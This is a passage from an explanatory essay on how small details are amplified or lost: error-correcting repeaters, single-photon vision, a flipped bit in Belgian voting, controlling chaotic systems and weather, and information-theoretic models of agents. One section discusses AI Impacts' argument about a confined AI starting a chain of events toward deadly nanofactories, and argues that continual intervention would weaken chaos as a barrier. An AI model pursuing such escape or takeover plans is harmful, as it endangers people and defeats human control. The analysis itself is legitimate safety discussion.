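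Even this bit eventually fades. With 11 copies, only about 0.07 bits remain after 2,000 stages. Using 21 copies cuts the chance of a bad vote to about 1.4 in a million, which leaves 0.97 bits after the same number of stages. With less than twice the wire at each stage, the bit travels a hundred times as far. This is why someone who wants a detail to reach a distant place can usually arrange it, if they can capture it cleanly at the start.

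A commenter on *The Telephone Theorem* objected that information can disappear and then come back, through error correction or by asking again. With repeaters, any one wire can lose the bit and a later wire can carry it again. But the theorem is about whole layers, and the 11 wires together never lost the bit. Once a majority of the wires are wrong, no later repeater can detect the error. The commenter was right that error correction lets information travel much further than the whispering game suggests. It does so by making each whole layer more reliable, which the theorem allows.

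### Single photons in the eye

Rod cells, which handle vision in dim light, amplify single photons chemically. In a dark rod, a small molecule called cGMP keeps channels in the cell's membrane open, letting current flow. A photon changes the shape of one molecule of rhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein. According to *Sensory Transduction in Photoreceptors and Olfactory Sensory Neurons*, the altered rhodopsin stays active for about 50 milliseconds and switches on about 20 copies of a second protein, transducin. These switch on an enzyme without further amplification, and each active enzyme can then break down thousands of cGMP molecules. The channels are very sensitive to this loss because each one closes if it loses just one of its three cGMP molecules.

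The result is a measurable dip in the current. According to *Pepperberg plot*, a modelling paper on mouse rods, one photon closes 5–10% of the open channels. In the model of mammalian rods in *Implications of dimeric activation of PDE6 for rod phototransduction*, the current dips by 4–5%, with only about 18 enzymes fully active at the peak. That model incorporates evidence that an enzyme does almost nothing until two transducins have attached to it. This requirement would also help with selection, since a single stray transducin would have little effect.

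The steps are random, like those in the photomultiplier. Rhodopsin drifts in the membrane and meets a variable number of transducins, and the enzymes stay active for varying times. But the rod reduces this variation. *Local, nonlinear effects of cGMP and Ca2+ reduce single photon response variability* attributes part of the reduction to changes in cGMP and calcium close to the active rhodopsin. Heat can also activate a rhodopsin molecule in darkness, and the cascade amplifies this false signal as if a photon had arrived.

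A signal in one rod still has to pass through the rest of the retina and the brain before a person can act on it. *Processing of single-photon responses in the mammalian On and Off retinal pathways* reports that a threshold at a later stage of the On pathway, one of the two main routes out of the retina, removes almost all single-photon responses. Such a threshold can keep the random noise of many rods out of the signal, but it also discards most responses to real photons.

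Tinsley, Molodtsov and colleagues (2016), in *Direct detection of a single photon by humans*, tested whether a person can detect a single photon. They used a crystal that occasionally turns one photon into a pair. A camera caught one of the pair, which showed that the other had gone towards the volunteer's eye. The volunteer first spent 35–40 minutes in the dark. Each trial then had two one-millisecond intervals, about 0.8 seconds apart, and a photon could arrive in only one of them. The volunteer picked the interval he thought contained the light and rated his confidence from 1 to 3.

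Three young men completed 30,767 trials, of which 2,420 counted as single-photon events. In those events, they picked the right interval 51.6% of the time, with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Luck alone would produce a result at least this good in about one experiment in 18 (P = 0.0545), just missing the usual threshold of one in 20. When the volunteers gave the highest confidence rating, they were right 60% of the time (P = 0.001). Only about 250 answers had that rating, judging from the published percentages.

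A low score is unsurprising, because the researchers estimated that only about 6% of these photons produced any signal in the retina. Someone who noticed every one of those signals and guessed on the other trials would score 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 53%. An accuracy of 51.6% corresponds to about 0.0007 bits of information per trial, and 60% to about 0.03 bits. So even if the effect is real, a person conveys very little information about a single photon, though the rod itself responds strongly.

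The statistics are weak. None of the three volunteers had a significant result on his own, even after up to 20 sessions, so the researchers pooled their results. They got a more convincing P value of 0.014 for all answers by adding an experiment with very faint ordinary light, in which more than one photon might sometimes have reached the eye. If the true accuracy is 51.6%, an experiment would need about 6,000 single-photon events for an 80% chance of passing the usual one-sided test. That would take about 77,000 trials at the same rate of single-photon events per trial. In favour of the result, the volunteers did no better than chance on high-confidence answers when the camera had caught no photon, so they probably weren't picking up some other cue.

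Paul Kwiat, a physicist at Illinois who works on the same question, welcomed the result in the Grainger College of Engineering's *Human eye can detect individual photons* (2016). A year later Holmes, Wang and Kwiat (2017), in *Correspondence*, argued that the study had too little statistical power, unsuitable analyses and contradictory results. Referees replied that the critics' estimate of the highest possible accuracy was too uncertain to overturn the main conclusion. Holmes and colleagues agreed, withdrew their paper in 2018 and called the experiment the best evidence for single-photon vision so far. That ranking seems about right to me, but it is still only one small experiment.

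In the same experiment, accuracy rose to 56% (P = 0.02) when the camera had registered another photon in the previous ten seconds. Tinsley and colleagues suggest that one photon briefly makes the visual system more sensitive to the next, so the eye's gain may not be fixed.

### Jordan's amplifier theory of organisms

In the 1930s, Pascual Jordan, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, based a theory of life on amplification. He insisted that living organisms have a unique ability to amplify quantum events into the large-scale world (McFadden, 2018, *Paper on history of Quantum Biology by me and Jim Al-Khalili*). If he was right, the summary of an organism, unlike that of a rock, would have to include events in single atoms or molecules.

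Moritz Schlick, the founder of the Vienna Circle, responded to Jordan's quantum interpretation of life in the journal *Erkenntnis* in 1935, according to Philosophie.ch. Jordan had belonged to the Nazi party since 1933, as *Quantum Mechanics in Context* notes, and his politics harmed the theory's reputation after the war. His politics are not evidence against the theory, but there are better reasons to doubt it.

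The ability to amplify a single quantum event isn't unique to life. The Soviet physicist Leonid Kubetsky proposed a multi-stage electron multiplier in 1930, and a photomultiplier can amplify the effect of a single photon, which Jordan thought only organisms could do. Gain is also only one of the three operations. Rods show that cells can amplify a single quantum event, but to extend this to the whole organism, someone would have to find the particular event that a cell selects and show that it survives all the later steps. And if the event is random, amplifying it only gives the organism a random action, as a coin toss could, which wouldn't explain how organisms act in ways that suit their circumstances.

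The idea still has some followers. *A Quantum–Classical Model of Brain Dynamics* treats Jordan's amplification as fundamental to living matter and describes a model that can include it, but including an effect in a model is not evidence that it occurs in brains. In *What is quantum biology?*, Scholes and Fleming (2026) list how quantum effects might reach the large scale as one of the field's open questions.

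### An extra 4,096 votes in Schaerbeek

On 18 May 2003, election officials in Schaerbeek, a part of Brussels, found that a candidate had received more personal votes than his whole party list. According to the Collège d'experts' *Rapport concernant les élections du 18 mai 2003* (2003), the official report on Belgium's electronic voting, investigators traced the problem to one polling station. They recounted its votes from the magnetic cards that voters had put in the ballot box, and the candidate's total fell by exactly 4,096.

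That number is 2¹², the value of the 13th binary digit of a counter, so a single bit changing from 0 to 1 would account for the whole error. The experts checked the program and found no instruction that could have caused it. They tested the computer for two days without finding a fault or reproducing the error. They concluded that a bit in the computer's memory had very probably flipped spontaneously.

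They didn't say what flipped it. Cosmic rays are a plausible explanation, but the evidence doesn't support blaming them outright, as an account in the newspaper Dawn did. Neutrons from space can strike the silicon in a chip and produce charged particles that disturb a transistor. But researchers often identify such a cause only by ruling out the others, as the engineer Bharat Bhuva explained in a talk that Gizmodo covered.

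If a particle caused the error, the voting computer failed the first of the three checks, selection, because something other than a vote had reached the input. It passed the other two. Its circuits amplified a tiny disturbance into thousands of votes and then preserved the result perfectly, since a memory circuit restores whichever bit it holds, even a wrong one. Because a device amplifies whatever reaches its input, more gain or restoration further along would only have delivered the wrong total more reliably.

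The false total also carried very little information about the particle. A reader could work out which bit had flipped, but not the particle's energy or direction, or even whether there had been a particle. If the same neutron had hit the wall of the polling station, it would have left no readable record.

The program had no double count or cross-check of its own. The officials caught the error because the candidate's total was inconsistent with the total for his list, and they could correct it because the magnetic cards held a separate copy of every vote. A flip in the third binary digit would have added only four votes, and quite possibly nobody would have noticed.

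## Telling scrambling from steering in chaotic systems

Small differences grow in a chaotic system without the circuits and power supply that the voting computer in Schaerbeek needed to turn one flipped bit into 4,096 votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the popular example of a butterfly in Argentina whose wingbeat causes a tornado in Texas three weeks later, while an otherwise identical world without the butterfly has no tornado. By the same reasoning, the position of one atom in a rock could eventually matter to the weather everywhere, even if nobody measured it. That would be a bigger problem for short summaries than an occasional person measuring such details with a microscope.

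Whether it is a problem depends on the difference between sensitivity and information. An outcome is sensitive to a detail if a small change in the detail would have changed the outcome. It carries information about the detail if someone could learn something about the detail by seeing the outcome. Chaos makes outcomes sensitive to nearly everything, but they usually carry almost no information about any one detail. An agent can change this by measuring a chaotic system and nudging it, though it may have to measure a great deal.

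### Magnified but unreadable

Wentworth's example, from 2021, is an ideal billiard table with no friction and perfectly elastic balls. Balls of radius R stand in a row, a distance L apart, and a player shoots along the row with a small error Δθ in the angle. By the time the first ball reaches the second, it is off-centre by about LΔθ. The two centres are 2R apart when the balls touch, so the second ball sets off at an angle that is wrong by roughly LΔθ/2R. Each collision therefore multiplies the error by about L/2R. If L = 20R, the factor is ten, and after nine collisions an error of a billionth of a radian has become

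10⁻⁹ × 10⁹ = 1 radian,

or about 57 degrees. By then the player has no idea where the balls are going. The total energy is still as predictable as it was at the start, because collisions don't magnify an error in it.

In the AXRP interview, Filan wondered why this counts as losing information. If a tiny difference in the starting positions makes a large difference later, he said, the balls are "doing an amazing job of measuring the initial state". Wentworth replied that they measure some very particular things very well, but not everything. Suppose we look at only the first ten binary digits of a chaotic quantity. After one step, those ten digits depend on the first 11 digits of the starting value, after two steps on the first 12, and after a hundred steps on more than a hundred. Ten digits can't store that many, so they store some mixture of them.

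The simplest mixture he mentions is XOR, which records only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Suppose we toss 100 fair coins, and Y records whether the number of heads is odd. Turning over any single coin changes Y, so Y is completely sensitive to every coin. But knowing Y tells us nothing about any single coin, or even about any 99 of them. We can use Y to work out a particular coin only if we already know the other 99.

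Suppose that 50 of the coins belong to a rock and 50 to the rest of the world, and that nobody knows how the second 50 landed. Even a complete description of the rock gives no information about Y, so I(X;Y) = 0. By the definition in the first section, a summary of the rock that omits all its coins is then sufficient for Y. The weather is presumably much like this. Moving one atom in the rock might have changed it, but so might moving any of a vast number of other atoms, and nobody at the river knows where those were.

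The encyclopedia credits the philosopher Robert Batterman with the view that chaos requires both stretching and folding. Stretching pulls neighbouring states apart. Folding keeps the system within bounds, which brings together states that started far apart and makes the outcome hard to trace back to its starting state. A rule that only stretches, such as repeatedly multiplying a number by 1.1, magnifies small differences, but anyone can recover the original number by dividing by 1.1 the same number of times.

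Even then, the information may still exist. Ideal billiards are reversible, so someone who knew every final position and velocity exactly could work backwards to the first shot. Filan made a similar point about quantum mechanics, which on the many-worlds interpretation never turns two different states into the same one. Wentworth agreed that many chaotic systems have this property. He said the information is lost between the system and the observer, because many different states look the same to someone measuring by eye with a ruler.

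In the telephone theorem, chaos alone doesn't remove any information if each layer is the complete state of an isolated, reversible system. It moves the information into digits too fine to measure and combinations too complicated to notice. Any small disturbance from outside then makes the information unrecoverable, because nobody can undo the motion without knowing about the disturbance.

Chan, Lang and Jenner describe a case in which information is unusable even without noise or imprecise instruments. A one-way permutation is a function that gives a different output for every input and is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Its output therefore contains all the information in its input, and the mutual information between them is as high as it can be, yet someone who has the output is no closer in practice to finding the input. Multiplying two large primes is similar. The product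 determines both primes, but if they are hundreds of digits long, no ordinary computer can recover them in a reasonable time.

They question the claim that different minds share abstractions. Two minds could contain the same information in forms that neither could translate into the other's, and measuring their mutual information would not detect this. The authors also mention existing work on a version of information theory that accounts for limited computing power. In the river example, the number of bits is only an upper limit on what the farmer could learn. Better instruments would help predict the billiard balls for a few more collisions, but they would not help someone invert a one-way function.

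### Choosing an outcome in the doubling map

One of the simplest chaotic systems is the doubling map. It takes a number between 0 and 1, doubles it, and drops the whole-number part. So 0.2 becomes 0.4, then 0.8, then 0.6 (from 1.6), then 0.2 again. The number 0.7 also becomes 0.4, which is an example of folding.

In binary, doubling moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole part deletes the digit that crosses the point:

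0.1011 → 0.011 → 0.11 → 0.1.

The first digit shows which half of the interval the state is in. After 30 steps, the half depends only on the 31st digit of the starting value. Filan's description fits this system fairly well, because a digit that was far too small to see has become the first digit without being changed. The system has only one variable and no noise, so nothing else mixes with the digit.

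Suppose somebody adds 2⁻³¹ (less than half a billionth) to x. After thirty doublings, this difference is 2⁻³¹ × 2³⁰ = 1/2, so the state always ends up in the opposite half from the one it would have reached otherwise.

| Steps ahead | Nudge that always switches the half | Binary digits needed to choose the half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.0005 | 11 |
| 20 | 0.0000005 | 21 |
| 30 | 0.0000000005 | 31 |

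To *choose* the half, the person has to know which one the state was heading for. Someone who knows the first 30 digits but not the 31st sees a 50% chance of each half both before and after the nudge. Let A be 1 if they nudge and 0 if they don't. The final half, Y, is the XOR of A and the 31st digit, so nudging changes Y but gives them no control over which half it is, and I(A;Y) = 0.

Someone who knows only the first 30 digits has no control over which half the state ends up in. If they also know the 31st, they can nudge the state only when it is heading for the wrong half, and they get the half they want every time.

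The same person could use the map to send a message. If they steer the state into the left half when the rock's atom is on the left, and into the right half when it is on the right, anyone who looks 30 steps later can read the atom's position. This is an agent-created channel with a gain of about a billion. The map provides the gain, as dynodes do in a photomultiplier, but the person has to select which half the state ends up in.

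All this assumes there is no noise. Suppose each step adds a random error with a standard deviation of one billionth. The map doubles the first error 29 times, the second 28 times, and so on, so the total after 30 steps has a standard deviation of

10⁻⁹ × √(1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4²⁹) ≈ 0.62.

The spread is more than half the interval, so the half where the system ends up is practically random and the nudge has achieved nothing. To bring the spread down to 0.05, the noise at each step would have to be about a sixth the size of the nudge.

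An agent that can act at every step has a much easier task. Suppose it wants to keep the state of the doubling map near the values 1/3 and 2/3, which alternate forever if nothing disturbs them. If the state is within a distance w of where it should be, one step later it is within 2w. The agent then asks one yes-or-no question, whether the state is too high. If it is, the error is between 0 and 2w, and subtracting w from the state brings the error back within w. If the state is too low, adding w does the same.

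With w = 0.001, the agent never has to nudge the state by more than a thousandth or know 31 digits at once. Over 30 steps it uses 30 answers, about as many as the single early nudge requires, but each is a rough reading that it takes when needed.

One bit per step is just barely enough here, and any noise makes it too little. If each step also adds an unknown error of up to η in either direction, the range grows to 2w + η, and one answer only reduces it to w + η/2. The range therefore widens by η/2 at every step until the agent loses control. With two answers per step, the agent can divide the range into four parts instead of two. This gives

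new w = (2w + η)/4 = w/2 + η/4,

which settles at w = η/2. If the noise is at most a millionth, the agent can keep the state within half a millionth of the pattern after each correction.

### How many bits control requires

Girish Nair and Robin Evans, and separately Sekhar Tatikonda and Sanjoy Mitter, proved general versions of this result in the early 2000s. It is now known as the data-rate theorem. In the simplest case, a controller tries to keep a quantity from growing without limit while the system multiplies it by a at every step:

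xₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + uₜ + noise.

The controller chooses uₜ but learns only R bits about x per step. It can succeed only if

R > log₂|a|,

and above that rate some method exists that works. For the doubling map, a = 2 and the limit is 1 bit per step. A billiard shot whose error grows tenfold at each collision would need more than 3.3 bits per collision.

A system with several variables has a growth factor λ for each independent direction in which its state can move. The controller then needs

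R > log₂|λ₁| + log₂|λ₂| + …,

where the sum includes only directions in which errors grow. With factors of 2, 3 and 0.5, for example, the limit is 1 + 1.58 = 2.58 bits per step. The third direction costs nothing because errors in it shrink without help.

The limit follows from a volume argument. The controller's information only narrows the state to a certain region. At each step the system expands that region along the growing directions, in this example by a factor of 2 × 3 = 6. R bits can distinguish at most 2ᴿ parts of the region. Unless 2ᴿ is greater than 6, the part that remains after each measurement keeps getting larger, until it no longer gives a useful estimate of the state. Like the data-processing inequality, this limit applies to every controller, however intelligent.

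The size of the noise affects how closely a controller can hold the state and how strong its nudges have to be, but not the minimum rate. The theorem assumes a linear system. Chaotic systems aren't linear, but a linear approximation is usually good close to a chosen motion, and the most famous method for controlling chaos relies on it.

### Controlling chaos with small adjustments

Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke published their method in 1990. It relies on the huge number of repeating motions in a chaotic system, all unstable. The system often passes close to one of these motions, and the method then keeps it from drifting away.

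1. Record the state once per cycle.
2. Look for two successive readings that are nearly the same. The system must then be close to a motion that repeats every cycle. Call the reading for that motion x*.
3. Use other readings near x* to estimate how a deviation d changes from one cycle to the next. Close to x*, the new deviation is roughly λd.
4. Change one adjustable setting p slightly and see how far the next reading moves. Call the shift per unit of change c.
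5. Wait for the system to come close to x* by itself. Then change p by δp = −λd/c, which makes the predicted deviation λd + cδp equal to zero.
6. Do this again every cycle. If the necessary change is ever larger than the permitted maximum, return p to normal and wait.

In a system with several variables, step 5 only has to put the state on a path along which it approaches x* without further intervention. The method doesn't require knowing the system's equations, because steps 2 to 4 use only measurements.

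The logistic map, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses as a model chaotic system, shows how small the adjustments can be. The rule is x → r·x(1 − x). With r = 3.9 it is chaotic, and its repeating point is x* = 1 − 1/3.9 = 0.7436. Near this point λ = 2 − 3.9 = −1.9, and c = 0.7436 × 0.2564 = 0.191, so the correction is

δr = 1.9d/0.191 ≈ 10d.

Suppose the state comes within 0.004 of x*. Without a correction, it would be 0.0077 away on the other side at the next step. Raising r by 0.04, or about 1%, reduces that distance to 0.00014, and the next correction to r has to be only about 0.0014. Without noise, the corrections soon shrink to almost nothing, and the system stays near x*, which it would otherwise have left.

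With adjustments limited to 1%, the agent has to wait for the state to land within about 0.004 of x*, which happens about once in a hundred steps. Halving the limit roughly doubles the wait. The method also can only hold the system in motions that the system already contains. An agent that wanted a different motion would have to push much harder.

William Ditto, S. N. Rauseo and Mark Spano tried the method on a real object in the same year. They clamped the bottom of an upright metal ribbon whose stiffness changes in a magnetic field. When they applied an oscillating field, the ribbon buckled under its own weight and swayed chaotically. A sensor measured its position once per cycle of the field, and the researchers used these readings to make small changes to the steady part of the field. Although they had no equations for the ribbon, they could make it repeat its motion every cycle or every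 two cycles, and switch between the two at will.

The path of a spacecraft among the Earth, the Moon and the Sun can also be chaotic, and NASA exploited this years before anyone had published the method. In 1978 it launched ISEE-3 to study the solar wind from an unstable orbit about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. In 1982, engineers began moving the spacecraft out of that orbit with a burn that changed its speed by only a few metres per second, compared with the Earth's orbital speed of about 30 kilometres per second. After 15 burns and five passes by the Moon, the last about 120 kilometres above the surface, ISEE-3 left for the comet Giacobini-Zinner. It became the first spacecraft to visit a comet when it flew through Giacobini-Zinner's tail in September 1985.

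The Moon's gravity provided most of the change in the spacecraft's course, but the engineers had to aim each lunar flyby very accurately. They tracked the spacecraft by radio and corrected its course repeatedly over a year and a half. To set the whole course with a single burn in 1982, they would have had to know the spacecraft's position and speed far more precisely than anyone did.

### Weather in simulations

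Weather control also faces the problem of the 31st digit. Takemasa Miyoshi points out in *A duality principle for chaotic systems* (2026) that a small nudge makes a large difference only after the period that forecasters can predict, so nobody can say in advance what that difference will be. He proposes treating control as the reverse of data assimilation, in which forecasters use observations to pull a model towards the real weather. Control would use interventions to pull the real weather towards a chosen run of the model.

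Miyoshi and Qiwen Sun introduced the control simulation experiment in 2022 as a way to test this. One run of a computer model stands in for nature. The controller can't see this run directly, so it makes its own forecasts from noisy observations and then nudges the nature run. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) write in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* that most earlier studies of weather modification compared runs with and without an intervention as if the controller could make perfect forecasts of any length.

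Miyoshi and Sun used Edward Lorenz's three-variable model of 1963, whose state circles one of two "wings" for a while and then switches unpredictably to the other. According to ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022), their controller ran three forecasts and nudged the system if any of them showed a switch. The system stayed on the chosen wing at least 80% of the time. Miyoshi and Sun reported that with longer forecasts, nudges smaller than 3% of the observation error were enough. Such small nudges could work because the controller repeated them, gave them time to grow, and needed only the direction that led away from a switch. Miyoshi and Sun told Physics World (*Weather could be controlled by making tiny changes to chaotic system*) that they aim to "control the weather within its natural variability", for example by moving rain to a place where it does less damage.

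Later experiments used a larger Lorenz model, whose variables form a ring like points around a circle of latitude. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, prevented extreme values with small nudges, even though the controller had only partial, imperfect observations of the ring. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) got a similar result with small, local, intermittent nudges. It also found that a controller with fewer parallel forecasts, and therefore poorer knowledge of the system, needed larger maximum nudges.

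The cyclone study by Sawada and colleagues is much more realistic. They simulated a storm in a box 2,000 kilometres wide, divided into 50 layers of cells 5 kilometres across. Every hour the controller received the wind, humidity and temperature at every second grid point in each direction, a million points in all (200 × 200 × 25). The errors were only 0.1 metres per second, 0.01 grams of water per kilogram of air and 0.1 degrees. It also received the storm's central pressure, with an error of 5 hectopascals. The controller used these readings and 100 parallel one-hour forecasts to determine where to remove water vapour from the lowest layer of air.

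The controller acted every hour for 72 hours, mostly about 250 kilometres from the storm's centre. It was meant to weaken the storm by raising its central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals. Sawada and colleagues ran six versions that confined the interventions to fewer and fewer places. Five weakened the storm, and the most restricted one failed. Drier air suppressed the tall clouds around the eye, which then released less heat.

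In the more economical versions, each intervention could cover less than 1,000 square kilometres, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the ocean. The controller typically removed about 0.5 grams of water per kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that is about

10⁹ m² × 500 m × 1.15 kg/m³ × 0.0005 ≈ 290 million kilograms,

or nearly 300,000 tonnes of water vapour in an hour. This is small for a cyclone, but nobody could call it microscopic. It is equivalent to a 25–50% reduction in evaporation from the sea surface below. Sawada and colleagues say that they don't claim to have shown that cyclones are controllable, and they didn't measure how often the method would succeed on other storms.

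Other recent work mostly looks for better ways to choose the intervention. *Comparative Analysis of Black-Box Optimization Methods for Weather Intervention Design* (2025) adjusts winds in a regional weather model without specifying how this would be done in reality. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) proposes "Weather Jiu-Jitsu", small, well-timed pushes to divert dangerous weather, but tests the approach on a simple model. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) uses forecasting models that learn from data, because conventional simulations take too much computation to run in large numbers.

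Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, explains why even a perfect choice would have only a temporary effect. To hold the whole atmosphere to a chosen path, people would have to make changes all over the planet. A realistic controller could act only in a small region, while the weather outside continued to drift away from the plan and blow in across the border. He estimates how long control can last as

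T ≈ (1/λ) · log[(γ + λ)·E_in / (b·E_out)].

Here E_in and E_out are the initial differences between the actual and desired weather inside and outside the region. The controller shrinks the difference inside at rate γ, the difference outside grows at rate λ, and b measures how strongly the outside affects the inside.

Because of the logarithm, large improvements add little time. If the differences outside double every day, making the expression in brackets ten times larger adds only 3.3 days. The formula also suggests choosing a goal that differs from the natural weather only inside the region, so that E_out is small.

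Sawada tested this on a chaotic equation in two dimensions, using 100 pairs of starting states and a target region covering 1/256 of the area. When the controller could act everywhere, a dense enough set of strong actuators made the system match the desired state. When the same actuators were placed only inside the target region, the region matched briefly before differences from outside overwhelmed the control. The duration of the match varied greatly between pairs, even with identical equipment, and tended to be longer when most of the initial difference was inside the region. The controller compared the actual and desired states continuously at every actuator, which would be hard to do in a real storm.

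### Faulty models, weak actuators and the pinball argument

In the cyclone experiment, the same model produced both the nature run and the controller's forecasts, so the controller's model was exactly right. Nobody has an exact model of the real atmosphere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "faithful model assumption" for the belief that a model matches its target closely enough, and regards this assumption as inadequate for nonlinear systems.

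In the doubling map, a tiny model error is enough to ruin a long forecast. Suppose the real system multiplies by 2.000000001 instead of 2. After 30 steps, a forecast that uses 2 is typically off by about half the interval, and a plan based on a single early nudge is useless. An agent that corrects at every step would hardly notice, because the faulty model adds at most a billionth to each step's error. Frequent measurement can therefore compensate for a poor model, as long as the model can predict the short time between corrections.

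An agent acting on a real system may also be unable to tell whether it had any effect. In September 1961, an aircraft dropped eight canisters of silver iodide into Cyclone Esther, and another aircraft then measured less kinetic energy near the eyewall. But storms also change by themselves, and there was no identical unseeded storm for comparison. Project Stormfury seeded a few more storms, the last in 1971, but as Sawada and colleagues note, it never confirmed a robust effect.

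AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes a broader argument about what no intelligence could do. Its example in AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* is a ball bouncing without friction among three disks of radius 2 centimetres, 5 centimetres apart. Each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least 2 × 5/2 = 5. An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, becomes

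10⁻¹⁰ m × 5¹² = 2.4 cm

after 12 bounces, which is larger than a disk's radius. AI Impacts concludes that nobody can aim well enough to keep the ball among the disks for longer, however intelligent they are.

The uncertainty principle allows a pinball to be aimed much more precisely than the width of an atom. AI Impacts says the principle matters at the atomic scale, but a pinball is much heavier than an atom. For an 80-gram ball moving at 1 metre per second, the limit is about 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times finer than the width of an atom. Gravitational-wave detectors already register movements of 40-kilogram mirrors that are far smaller than an atom. The finer limit raises the maximum only from 12 bounces to about 22, so the main point still holds. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes this as logarithmic returns, because each extra bounce takes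 five times the precision.

*Agents as Amplifiers* accepts that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when its exact path isn't. It gives the example of weather forecasts, which become useless after about ten days, while historical averages still provide some information about next July's weather. In Wentworth's terms, an average like that is a good candidate for a summary.

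AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) applies the argument to a story about a confined AI. The AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, which starts a long chain of events that ends in nanofactories able to kill everyone. AI Impacts calls such stories ridiculous because chaos would break the chain somewhere. It adds that people can partly control the weather, for example by seeding clouds, if they adjust their actions every day as the uncertainty grows.

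This distinction limits the argument to plans that nobody can revise. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* replies that chaos limits what a superintelligent AI could do but wouldn't stop it from outsmarting people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* expects a capable system to choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. Both replies seem right as far as they go. The tone-of-voice story is implausible because the AI acts once and then waits. If it could watch what happened and keep intervening, it would need only a steady supply of information, according to the data-rate theorem, and chaos would be a much weaker objection.

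In pinball, a camera accurate to a tenth of a millimetre could predict about three bounces ahead. A machine that also nudged the ball after every bounce could keep it among the disks indefinitely, provided the nudges were strong and accurate enough and the machine received only a little more than log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information about the ball each time.

A real table has no such machine between the disks. Its flippers are at the bottom, so a player can only watch the bounces at the top. According to AI Impacts, professionals catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that bring it back to them, which keeps it away from the chaotic parts of the table. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* pointed out that control usually works this way.

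## Counting what an acting agent adds to the summary

We can use a small model to count exactly how much longer an agent makes the summary that someone far away would need. We can't work this out just from knowing that an agent needs information to control a pinball or a storm.

### A thousand bits and a flag

A system consists of 1,000 bits, X₁ to X₁₀₀₀, which stand for the microscopic details of a rock or a gas. Each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the others are. When no agent is present, only information about their total, S, reaches a distant place.

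The total is usually near 500, with a standard deviation of √250, or about 16. It follows a bell curve closely, so its uncertainty is about

H(S) ≈ ½ log₂(2πe × 250) = 6.03 bits.

Someone at the distant place therefore learns roughly 6 of the system's 1,000 bits of information. S is a sufficient summary for that place because no other information about the system gets there.

Now an agent reads bit 17. If it is 1, the agent raises a flag that people at the distant place can see. If it is 0, the flag stays down. The distant state Y now consists of the total S and the flag A. For someone who already knows the total, the flag adds

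I(X;A | S) = H(A | S) − H(A | X,S) = H(X₁₇ | S).

The term H(A | X,S) is zero because anyone who knows all 1,000 bits knows where the flag is.

The total gives very little away about any one bit. If it is 520, each bit is 1 with probability 0.52, which leaves 0.9988 bits of uncertainty. In general, when a probability is a small distance δ from one half, the uncertainty is about 1 − 2.885δ² bits. Here δ² averages 250/1,000² = 0.00025, so

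H(X₁₇ | S) ≈ 1 − 2.885 × 0.00025 = 0.9993 bits.

The sufficient summary is now the total and bit 17, which together come to 7.03 bits. The other 999 bits still affect the distant place only through the total.

### Changing the policy

The agent could have followed a different rule, and some rules add much less than others.

| The flag goes up if | Bits it adds beyond the total |
| --- | --- |
| bit 17 is 1 | 0.999 |
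| bits 17 and 18 are the same | 1.000 |
| the first ten bits are all 1 | 0.011 |
| the total is above 500 | 0 |
| the number of ones among all 1,000 bits is odd | 0 |
| the number of ones among the first 999 bits is odd | 0.999 |

The flag for ten ones adds little because it is almost always down. The last two rules look nearly the same, but a flag for whether the total is odd adds nothing for anyone who already knows the total. If the agent leaves out bit 1,000, anyone who knows both the flag and the total can work out that bit. The number of details a policy uses is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds.

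No policy can add more than one bit. The flag has only two positions, so seeing it removes at most one bit of uncertainty.

A summary that serves several policies must be longer. Suppose k agents each raise a flag for a different bit. The shortest sufficient summary is then those k bits and the total of the rest.

| Bits with a flag of their own | Length of the summary (bits) |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.0 |
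| 1 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 16.0 |
| 100 | 106.0 |
| 500 | 505.5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 |

A summary T that is sufficient for *every* one-bit policy must determine the whole system. One such policy sets the flag equal to bit 1, so T must determine bit 1. The same is true of every other bit, so T can't be shorter than 1,000 bits.

This model can therefore support both the objection from the rock and the reply to it. Any particular agent with a flag adds at most one bit to the summary, but a summary that has to work for every possible agent of this kind can't leave anything out.

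### When nobody knows which bit the agent read

Suppose instead that the agent picks one of the 1,000 bits at random, raises the flag if that bit is 1, and doesn't tell anyone which bit it was. If the total is 520, someone who knows only the total expects to see the flag up with probability 0.52. Someone who knows all 1,000 bits expects exactly the same, because 520 of the 1,000 possible choices lead to a raised flag. In symbols,

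P(A = 1 | X) = S/1000.

The flag depends on the system only through the total, so I(X;A | S) is exactly 0, however many bits the system has. The flag is still almost as unpredictable as a coin toss, but all of that uncertainty comes from the agent's choice.

If the agent also announces the number of the chosen bit, K, by painting it on the flag, the missing information comes back:

I(X;K,A | S) = I(X;K | S) + I(X;A | S,K) = 0 + 0.9993 bits.

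The number alone gives no information about the system, and the flag alone adds nothing to the total, but together they add nearly one bit, much as a coded message becomes readable with its key.

In an intermediate case, an agent might read bit 17 half the time and a random bit the other half, without announcing which. The flag is then up with probability about 0.75 if bit 17 is 1 and about 0.25 if it is 0, so it adds about 0.19 bits. A distant reader who knows how the agent chooses can still learn something about bit 17 from the flag.

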